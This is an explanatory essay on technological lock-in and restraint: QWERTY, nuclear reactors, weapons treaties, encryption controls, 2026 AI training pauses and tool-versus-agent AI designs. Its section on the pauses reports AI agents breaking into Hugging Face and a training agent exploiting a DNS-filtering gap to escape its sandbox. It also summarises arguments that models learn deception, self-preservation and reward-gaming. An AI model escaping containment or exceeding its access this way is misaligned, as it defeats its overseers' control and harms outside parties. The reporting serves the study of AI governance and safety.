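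The result depends on the benefits of adoption continuing to grow. If they stopped growing after a design's second adopter, an R buyer would never value B above A, and both designs could survive. Adoption can also make a design less attractive, as with hydroelectric power, where builders use the best dam sites first. In the example, if each earlier adopter subtracted 1 from a design's value instead of adding 1, the three orders for B would reduce its value to 7 for an S buyer, who could get 8 from A. Both types would then buy A until it had nearly caught up, and in the long run the designs would share the market about equally.

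Arthur also assumed that buyers can't wait or change their minds later, that they consider only what each design is worth today, and that neither design has an owner who could cut its price to build a lead. These assumptions often fail in real markets. But lock-in can still happen when buyers look ahead, as Arthur noted in 1989. If people expect B to win, they have a further reason to buy it now.

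### When is the winner a mistake?

In this example, when B wins, each R buyer gets 2 less than if A had won, and each S buyer gets 2 more. Neither design is better overall, so the path dependence does no harm in total. With the direction of clock hands, nobody is worse off at all. Arthur mentions a fifteenth-century clock in Florence cathedral whose hands turned counterclockwise, a convention that later disappeared.

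Arthur changed the numbers to show how a market could settle on the worse design. Suppose every buyer initially values A at 10 and B at 4, but every ten people who adopt a design raise its value, by 1 for A and by 3 for B. With ninety adopters, B would be worth 31 and A would be worth 19. But the first buyer chooses A because it is worth more at the start. That makes A more attractive to the next buyer, so every later buyer chooses A too.

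The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who have disputed many claims of this kind, replied in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995) that if B were better, a company could profit by owning it and selling it cheaply at first. In the example, discounts to the first twenty buyers would total about 63. By the time B had ninety adopters, it would be worth 21 more than the unused A, so the company could easily recover its money.

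This is a good reply when somebody owns the better design and knows how good it will become, but people often don't know that about a new technology. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that ignorance can lead to outcomes people later regret. They don't count these as inefficient, since nobody could have done better with the knowledge available. They see a market failure only if people could have recognized a better outcome and reached it at a cost lower than the benefit.

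That is a sensible standard for deciding whether a government should have intervened. As Puffert argues, it is less useful for explaining history, because a design can be worse than its rival would have been and still cost too much to replace. Showing that the winning design is worse requires evidence of how the losing design would have performed if people had adopted and improved it as much as the winner.

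### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example is the standard QWERTY typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his machine partly to stop the typebars from jamming. The arms manufacturer Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters existed in the United States, and newer mechanisms were removing the need for the layout. A rival keyboard, the Ideal, had ten letters in its main row that could spell more than 70% of English words.

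David attributes QWERTY's victory to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. Teachers taught it on Remington's layout. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted the layout that most offices had. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY too.

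The economist Paul David concluded that the typewriter industry had standardized too early "on the wrong system", the QWERTY keyboard. As evidence, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a rival layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented in 1932. In those experiments, retraining typists on the rival layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

The evidence that Dvorak's keyboard layout was better than QWERTY was poor. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. A discussion on Yarchive, a collection of old internet posts, describes two of the flaws in the Navy study. The study compared groups of typists who were not alike, and it measured their progress differently. For the Dvorak group it compared speeds on the first and last days, but for the QWERTY group it compared average speeds over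 the first four and last four days. A typist who gained one word a minute each day for twenty days would show a gain of 19 by the first method and 16 by the second.

The US government's General Services Administration later commissioned a more careful test from Earle Strong. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, typists needed 100 hours of training on Dvorak to regain their old speed. Strong then trained them further alongside QWERTY typists of equal ability and found no advantage for Dvorak. This is good evidence against retraining experienced typists, but weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn, because everyone in the study had started on QWERTY.

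Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman put it at about 10%. If Dvorak saved 5% of typing time and retraining took 100 hours, a typist would need 2,000 hours of typing to break even. That is about a year for a full-time typist but more than five years for someone who types for an hour a day. The Apple IIc of the 1980s had a switch that converted its keyboard to Dvorak, so its owners didn't need to buy new equipment. Most people have still kept QWERTY, which suggests that any benefit is too small to be worth the trouble.

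The dispute over Dvorak doesn't settle how QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that makers of rival typewriters could have trained typists themselves, but Puffert points out that they gave no evidence that any did in the years that mattered. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, tested several stories about the keyboard's origins with probability calculations and search experiments, and found strong support for David's arguments.

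Some critics doubt that markets ever get stuck with inferior products. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes laboratory experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in which no market got stuck with one. But coordination is probably much easier in a laboratory than among thousands of typists, schools and offices. QWERTY is a fairly convincing case of path dependence, but at most a minor mistake.

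### Light-water reactors

Light-water reactors dominate nuclear power today. They use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. In the industry's first years, however, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan traced the adoption of light-water reactors to the US Navy, which had developed them for submarines. During the Cold War, the US government cared more about quickly demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear power than about finding the most efficient design. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* describes how Admiral Hyman Rickover's team adapted a naval reactor for the first American nuclear power plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and had it running in less than four years. Engineers kept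 learning from light-water plants, which made the design the sensible choice for the next buyer.

In Arthur's terms, the Navy placed the early orders, much as the Air Force did for numerical control. Submarines need compact reactors and power stations on land don't, so the Navy's reasons for its choice had little to do with what electricity companies needed. Cowan also saw good scientific and engineering reasons to think another design might have been better if it had received as much development.

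The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) provides evidence for an explanation that relies less on accident. Light-water reactors outperformed their rivals in the experimental and demonstration plants that the government's Atomic Energy Commission sponsored before the commercial boom. But light-water reactors had already benefited from naval development, so Cowan's account predicts the same result. A fair comparison would have required similar spending on the other designs beforehand.

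Utilities then ordered about 70 gigawatts of reactors before full-scale plants had operated, so it is hard to believe they were choosing on proven merit. Two manufacturers had sold 14 plants at fixed "turnkey" prices and lost heavily on them, and those low prices led other utilities to underestimate what a plant would cost. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect the owner of a superior design to sell early units at a loss, and the manufacturers did roughly that, whether or not they intended to. But nobody yet knew whether the design was superior, and low early prices can entrench a bad design as well as a good one.

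Other countries' experience is ambiguous. Britain built gas-cooled reactors into the 1980s before choosing a light-water design for its Sizewell B plant, while Canada stayed with heavy-water reactors. These programs show that the alternatives could generate power commercially. Britain may have switched because light-water reactors were better all along, or because engineers by then had decades more experience with them.

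Light-water reactors' lead has also become part of the institutions around them. The "Generation III+" designs that companies promoted around 2000 evolved from existing light-water reactors (Cato Institute, 2025). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Right Sizing Reactors* (2026) says the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's structure suits large light-water plants. The Alliance also describes modeling in which small, factory-built reactors cost more than large ones at first but become cheaper within the first dozen units. That depends on manufacturers getting enough orders to justify building the factories, the same obstacle that B faced in Arthur's second example.

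### Why a bad lock-in is hard to prove

Researchers can test Dvorak's keyboard by teaching people to type on it. To test whether another reactor design would have been better, they would have to build a series of reactors, since the first few would include the mistakes that light-water engineers had decades to correct. Calculations are a poor substitute for building and using a design. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam car could weigh about as much as a gasoline car and cost no more to fuel. Even if that was right, the calculation leaves out the faults that drivers and mechanics would have discovered in use.

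The evidence is better where people eventually switched. Until the mid-twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, old-fashioned wagons, many owned by the coal mines. The economic historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert describes, calculated that larger, modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% on the investment. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and the law required it either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to compensate their owners. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalized both the railways and the mines.

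Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, though Scott found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries. Scott didn't calculate whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the ownership rules earlier, so the wagons may not meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard. Still, they are much better evidence of a costly lock-in than QWERTY is.

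### Momentum and the problem of timing

Arthur's buyers would abandon a design if a better deal came along, but in real industries people build careers and companies around a design and then defend it. In *Technological momentum*, an essay in Smith's collection on technological determinism, the historian Thomas Hughes (1994) took a middle position between determinism and social constructivism. He argued that society can shape a young technological system fairly easily, but that a mature system increasingly shapes society because so many people, skills and investments are attached to it.

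Hughes had studied the early history of electric power. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* recounts how small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for years. Nuclear power shows how momentum can build. Milton Shaw, who led the Shippingport team, became the Atomic Energy Commission's director of reactor development in 1964. An engineer who had made his name with a light-water plant now had great influence over which reactors the government developed. Momentum is a looser idea than Arthur's because it can't be used to calculate when a system will become hard to change, but it covers political and professional interests that his model leaves out.

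Even if technologies are easiest to change when they are young, correcting them early is difficult, as Collingridge (1980) explained in *The social control of technology*. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. The American utilities were in this position because they ordered most of their plants before they had reliable figures for the cost of building and running reactors.

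David Collingridge's remedy was to worry less about predicting a technology's effects and more about keeping decisions reversible, but this has a drawback too. In Arthur's first example, suppose a government keeps both designs in use by splitting twenty orders equally. The next buyer's favorite design is then worth 20 to them. If all twenty orders had gone to one design, that design would be worth 28 or 30 to the same buyer. Keeping the choice open is worthwhile only if there is a good chance of discovering that the more popular design is the wrong one.

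Arthur suggested that a government with a clear favorite should support it at the outset, when a little help has a large effect. He also recognized that governments may not know which design deserves the help, and that exploring many unfamiliar technologies is expensive. Collingridge's dilemma is most severe when harms appear only after wide use, and milder when engineers can learn from small trials or a danger is plain from the start.

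The dilemma also explains how people who disagree about whether a design was chosen or inevitable can both be right, if they are thinking of different dates. Sholes could have arranged his keys differently in 1870, but by 1910 a single typewriter company had almost no chance of replacing QWERTY. This kind of lock-in fixes the design but has no bearing on whether somebody would have invented the typewriter anyway.

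## Have societies refused or delayed technologies that offered large advantages?

The best time to avoid getting locked in to a technology is before anyone has built much of it, but some societies have refused one even later. Austria finished a nuclear power station in the 1970s and never switched it on. Barnett and colleagues accept that such refusals happen, but they argue that restraint works only where a good substitute exists or the advantage is slow to arrive. They think neither is true of AI. If they are right, history should contain no case in which people gave up a quick, large advantage that they could not get another way.

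Restraint can be a pause, a redirection, or a permanent refusal. Development resumes after a pause and continues in a different form after a redirection. Evidence for one kind of restraint is not evidence for the others. For example, a company that stops for two weeks hasn't shown that it could stop permanently.

### How researchers found their cases

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people have delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. He defines restraint as a decision to indefinitely withhold from developing, or at least deploying, a technology, which excludes temporary delays. Maas has compiled a preliminary longlist of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and he says many need much more investigation.

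The research group AI Impacts used a stricter rule to choose cases for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects situations in which someone might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. This rule excludes many easy cases, since an electricity company that cancels a reactor to avoid losing money hasn't resisted a temptation. It also excludes cases in which people held back to protect themselves. Those cases matter for AI because a system that escaped its developer's control could harm the developer too, and people probably find it easier to give up something they believe could hurt them.

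Neither collection can show how often societies exercise restraint, because both projects looked for cases of it. The published histories of automation disputes have a similar limitation. Long lists also tend to include technologies that were not good enough yet. Early electric cars lost to gasoline cars because their batteries were heavy and held little energy, though fashion may also have played a part.

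A few good cases are enough to test a claim that something never happens. The five below are all four modern examples from Barnett and colleagues' essay, plus biological weapons.

| Technology | Advantage at stake | Substitute | How outsiders could detect a violation | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | A child with one person's genes | IVF, donated eggs and sperm | A genetic test, if someone knows whom to test | Nearly 30 years so far |
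| Nuclear power | Steady electricity with little carbon | Coal, gas, hydropower, later wind and solar | Power stations are easy to see | Austria: since 1978. US: no new construction approvals from 1978 to 2012 |
| Nuclear weapons | Deterring invasion, destroying a city with one bomb | No comparable weapon, but an ally's protection for some states | Inspections, satellites, sensors that pick up test explosions | Most states: since the treaty of 1970 or earlier |
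| Biological weapons | Cheap mass killing | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Mostly defectors and accidents, as the treaty has no inspectors | US: since 1969. The Soviet Union cheated until at least 1992 |
| Strong encryption (US controls) | Private communication and safe online trade | Weaker encryption, or encryption the government can unlock | Almost impossible once the code is online | Government-readable chip: about 3 years. Export limits: until 2000 |

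### Cloning and nuclear power

Human cloning fits the claim but is a weak test of it. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell and the only lamb born from 277 attempts. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai reported two cloned monkeys, after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. At that rate, producing one human baby would require about 40 embryos and ten women, most of whom would lose a pregnancy or never become pregnant. Barnett and colleagues write that human cloning became feasible about a generation ago. However, nobody has shown that it can be done safely. Few people would gain much from it either, so societies have not given up a large advantage by forgoing it.

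The cloning norm would also be hard to police. In 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, announced that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never allowed anyone to test the claim. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar norm by editing the genes of embryos that became twin girls. The public found out only after the birth, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. Human cloning may have stayed rare or nonexistent mainly because few people want it enough to take such risks.

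Nuclear power offered larger advantages, but the long gap in American approvals of new reactors is poor evidence of restraint. Electricity companies were already canceling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because construction costs had risen sharply and demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast. The United States also kept running its existing reactors.

In 1978 Austrians voted, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to open the finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and parliament then banned nuclear power. Germany kept to its nuclear phase-out even after Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022 and gas became more expensive, postponing the closure of its last three reactors by only three and a half months. Both countries could still burn coal or import electricity, so neither case shows a society refusing a technology it had no substitute for. France still came to get most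 of its electricity from reactors, because these refusals determined what one country would use and had little effect on whether the technology existed.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear weapons are the true test of whether people can control technology, and that they prove people can't. This is fair for the world as a whole, since five states had tested a bomb within twenty years of the first test. But in 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he could imagine a world in the 1970s with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states, and more than sixty years later there are nine.

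Some states have given up nuclear weapons or programs to build them. Sweden had a program and the industry to complete it, but gave it up in the 1960s. Taiwan and South Korea ended their programs under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Nuclear weapons offered an immediate advantage that no other weapon could match. If societies always adopted technologies with such large advantages, these states would not have given them up.

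Barnett and colleagues could reply that such states had a substitute, the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. This reply fits West Germany and Japan, but it fits Sweden less well, because Sweden belonged to no alliance, although its leaders may have counted on American help. Even for West Germany and Japan, the substitute was political, and the United States created it partly to stop its allies from building bombs. Governments that want restraint can therefore sometimes create the conditions for it.

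Kennedy's figure may also have been too high. Many states had little use for a bomb, so the difference between his number and the nine states that have one doesn't show how much treaties achieved. Inspection had mixed results. International inspectors missed Iraq's secret program in the 1980s, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But making bomb material takes large, specialized plants, which has given other governments years to notice and apply pressure.

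President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. The United States, like the Soviet Union, had nuclear weapons as a substitute, and Nixon could use them to answer a germ attack. His advisers also worried that American research would teach poorer countries to make a cheap weapon of mass killing. A strong country could therefore gain from a general ban, even one it couldn't verify.

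The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own program, which employed tens of thousands of people under the cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Defectors described the program to Western governments from 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

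The Soviet germ weapons program is consistent with the claim that restraint requires a substitute, but it shows that having a substitute doesn't guarantee restraint. The Soviet Union built germ weapons despite having thousands of nuclear warheads, partly because its officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspectors might have reassured each side about the other, but the Biological Weapons Convention didn't provide for any.

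### Encryption

The American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted what companies could export. For much of the 1990s the limit was a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values. Each additional bit doubles the number, so a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a 40-bit key in about eight days on his institute's spare computers. The government also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting officials obtain the keys, but hardly anyone bought it.

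Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Investigators pursued him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Meanwhile, his supporters printed the source code as a book, which they could legally export for people overseas to scan. The government lifted most of its export limits in 2000.

The failure of US export controls on strong encryption fits the claim, because strong encryption was immediately useful and weak encryption was a poor replacement. But the controls had a lasting effect on design. In 2015, fifteen years after the policy ended, researchers discovered that many websites and browsers still supported the old export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could trick them into using it.

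This was also an odd kind of restraint, because the American government kept strong encryption for itself while trying to keep it from others. Barnett and colleagues' older examples are similar. Catholic monarchs tried to license and censor printing, and Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century. In each case an authority tried to stop other people from copying a technology they wanted. That is different from persuading a few capable states or companies not to build something, and probably harder.

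### What made restraint easier

Societies can clearly refuse or delay a technology more easily when it has substitutes or its benefits arrive slowly. The claim that they do so only under these conditions is a decent rule of thumb, but it doesn't hold in every case unless a military alliance counts as a substitute for a nuclear bomb. If "substitute" is defined that broadly, it will be hard to find a technology without one.

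The claim also leaves out how much a technology costs to make and how hard it is to hide. Nuclear weapons and strong encryption both offered something unique, but efforts at restraint were much more successful with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium or plutonium, than with encryption software, which anyone could copy for free. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of these factors from other differences between the cases, but they are at least as good an explanation as the size of the advantage.

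AI has features of both. Training a leading model takes a huge data center full of specialized chips, which a government could find and inspect. The finished model is a set of files. If its developer publishes them or someone steals them, controlling the model becomes much like controlling PGP.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies at the front of AI development slowed parts of their work several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold in August while staff ran smaller tests. OpenAI wrote of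 "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

A second pause followed on September 20. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the filtering of the system that turns website names into network addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conditions for resuming, which were that it confirm the gap was closed and attack its own system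 to look for others. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted on October 1, after 11 days.

This episode was partly a redirection. The Beijing news site 千龙网 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI said it would never restart the run in which the agent escaped, and would begin a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. OpenAI also moved its training to environments without live internet access. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* listed containment in such sandboxes as the first of several standing layers of defense.

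OpenAI gave up only a small advantage. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running, and the pause lasted 11 days, a short time even in this industry. The company also had selfish reasons to stop, since another break-in could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits. By AI Impacts' rule, the pause is at best a partial case of resisted temptation. But it is good evidence that a leading company can halt its most valuable work within days of finding a specific fault, without waiting for its competitors.

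Anthropic later slowed down too, though no particular accident prompted it. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His main reasons, quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, were to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This is better evidence of foresight than either of OpenAI's pauses, but most of the delay was still to come when Amodei announced it, and it has a planned end.

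### Limits that companies might agree on

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

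OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. This refusal is conditional, and in the meantime OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word (strictly, the next fragment of text) a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. A better model has a lower score. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures a week earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that publishing them helps competitors see where OpenAI stands,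 but saying that shared safety measures are more urgent.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he wrote that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete scheme would have to make up for them. Loss measures only the first stage of training, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

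Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence of how much progress a cap on perplexity would still allow. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did among the leading open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leaders' scores rose by 10 points in a year, a freeze on perplexity would still allow a rise of about 5. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies neatly to the most advanced closed models. Companies under a cap would also put more effort into the methods it did not restrict, so progress could be faster than this estimate suggests. A cap on perplexity alone would therefore slow and redirect AI development without stopping it.

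Limiting computing power instead raises the question of which uses to limit. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to separate the computing work that makes AI more capable from work on safety or products. They want a definition that companies couldn't evade by relabeling their projects. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would also restrict safety research.

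Outsiders would also need access to check any of this, and the companies' wish for secrecy makes that access harder to get. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had unusually good access and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. That would be far more access than the Biological Weapons Convention ever provided. But Anthropic could presumably withdraw it, and a rival cannot confirm redacted evidence for itself.

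Even companies willing to agree to hold back stronger models face legal doubts. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit their output, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement even if its purpose was safety. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer pausing separately, which is legally safer but less likely to last. A government could remove the doubt by setting the limit itself.

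Governments have so far agreed to much less. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. It put no limit on what companies could build, yet the United States and Britain declined to sign it. An agreement without the leading country can spread good practice among its members, but it gives them no assurance that a powerful rival is holding back. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, backed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from the start, although France and China didn't join until 1992.

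### Would a rival build it anyway?

The usual objection to restraint is that someone else, most often China, would build the same thing. How soon a rival could do so depends heavily on computing power, and since 2022 American export controls have made it harder for Chinese companies to get the most advanced AI chips. If a rival's largest data center had a tenth of the leader's capacity, and both used their chips equally well, a training run that took the leader 30 days would take the rival about ten months.

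This example exaggerates the rival's disadvantage in some ways. It compares single sites, but a determined government could combine several. Training methods also improve, so a follower needs less computing power than the leader did. The follower can also learn from the leader's published research and its models' answers. But if the gap were anywhere near that large, the leader would be unlikely to lose its place by pausing for 11 days, or even six weeks.

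OpenAI's nearer rivals are American. Anthropic or Google could pass it within weeks while it pauses, which is presumably what Altman and Brockman meant when they wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The US government has authority over all these companies, so it could bind them to a common pause without China's agreement. OpenAI says it will also advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

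To keep a capability out of the world for decades, the United States would need China's cooperation and inspections that both sides trusted. If the rival with a tenth of the leader's capacity doubled it every year, it would reach the leader's present capacity in a little over three years. No society has yet given up a technology as widely useful as advanced AI through that kind of cooperation and inspection. The closest precedent is nuclear weapons. Inspectors, alliances and pressure kept the number of countries with nuclear weapons far below what Kennedy feared, but did not stop the weapons from existing.

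## Which AI designs with claimed safety advantages compete with the dominant one?

The leading AI companies build their best systems in much the same way. They first train one large, general model to predict text, using an enormous amount of human writing and code. They then train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people like and results that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests. Finally, they deploy it as an agent, with software that lets the model run commands, use websites, check the results and try again until it finishes a task.

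Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that there is a danger at each stage. Human writing gives the model examples of deception and self-preservation to imitate. Reinforcement learning can reward it for satisfying the literal wording of a goal but not its purpose. Acting as an agent then gives it the means to do damage. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were systems of this type.

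Some researchers propose AI systems that leave all actions to people. Others propose changing the training so that the model never acquires goals, or keeping its reasoning in words that people can read. A design like these has failed on merit only if someone built a workable version and it did worse at what users wanted. If nobody paid to build one, its absence from the market is little evidence either way.

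### Tool AI and bounded services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool AI in 2012. He was criticizing the Singularity Institute, a small research group that warned of superintelligent agents pursuing their own goals. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Tools and agents both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows a person the result, including the action's likely effects and other options that scored well.

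An AI asked how to prevent human suffering might find two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. If the AI is a tool that only lists plans, a person can reject the first one, while an agent might carry it out. Karnofsky's everyday example of a tool, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes but leaves the driving to people. He thought nearly all software worked this way. Even Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its candidate answers and their scores without speaking. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* quotes his conclusion that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities.

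Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that tool AI was far from trivial to build and that it wasn't obvious people should or would develop AGI that way. One difficulty is summarizing a plan's effects for the people deciding whether to approve it. Google Maps can describe a route in a line because drivers care mostly about time and distance. A plan to cure all diseases would have too many effects to list, so the system would have to judge which ones people want to know about. If it judged badly, it could leave out an effect that would have made them reject the plan.

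In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) extended the idea from single systems to a large collection of them, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Each system would perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or checking a circuit design, and together they could do everything an AGI could do. Drexler offered this as an alternative to the single goal-pursuing mind that, he objected, most studies of superintelligence imagined. Some of the services would do AI research, so the collection could grow and improve without any one system being in charge of it. In an earlier talk of the same name, he said that agents would exist in this world as products but would not be central to it. He also argued that services were the short path to superintelligence, so choosing them would not mean a delay.

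The safety advantage would come from keeping each task narrow. A translation service doesn't need money or computing power beyond what its current document requires, and people can use one service to check another's work. The advantage shrinks if customers start asking for open-ended services like "run my company".

### Were tools bound to become agents?

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs would lose to agent AIs for two reasons. Agents are more useful, since they don't have to wait for a person. They also become more intelligent, because they can choose their own actions, including which data to learn from, which calculations to run and which outside resources to consult.

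A rough example shows the size of the first advantage. Suppose an agent repairs a program in 100 steps of ten seconds each, or about 17 minutes. If a person must approve every step and takes 30 seconds each time, the job takes 67 minutes, including 50 minutes of the person's time. If the person approves only the five riskiest steps, it takes about 19 minutes. There is strong pressure to stop approving every step but very little to stop approving a few important ones, provided someone can identify them in advance.

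Later events support Gwern's first reason well. Karnofsky's default picture was right at first. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it was a tool that wrote answers for people to use as they chose. Within about three years, companies were selling agents built on the same kind of model. Programming shows the change most clearly. GitHub's Copilot began in 2021 by suggesting the next few lines of code for a programmer to accept or reject, and by 2025 it could also work through a whole task alone. Programmers could have kept using only the suggestions, but many chose to delegate more.

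Developers also spent heavily on training models to be good agents, so the two designs were not equally developed. But the same companies sold both and had a strong incentive to make the tools good, so a shortage of money can't explain why tools became less competitive.

The evidence for the second reason is good, but it shows only that reinforcement learning makes models better at answering questions. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems in a hard American high-school mathematics contest, and that o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, solved 74%. Gwern counts choosing the next step of a calculation as an action, and in that broad sense o1 learned by acting. But o1 could still serve as a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because a person could read its answer and decide what to do. People can get this benefit without giving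 a model access to, for example, a bank account.

Tools also remain in use where a prediction is all users need. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. An agent may use AlphaFold, but making AlphaFold an agent would add little.

Tool AI has had a reasonably fair test as the main form of general AI, and it lost because it was less useful for jobs that people would rather hand over entirely. It did not lose on safety, since companies were testing what customers would pay for, and most of the harm from an agent that went badly wrong could fall on people other than those customers.

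It is harder to judge whether Drexler's services would have worked. Companies now often divide a job among several agents and have one model check another's work, which resembles his proposal. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* restates it for the age of large language models, treating general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. However, many of today's agents are copies of the same few general models with different instructions, so a fault in the model can appear in both the worker and the checker. Separately developed services might be safer, but they would probably cost more, since each would need its own training. The Oxford institute that published Drexler's report closed in 2024, and no large developer is known to have built a full system of this kind for the sake of safety.

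### A predictor without goals

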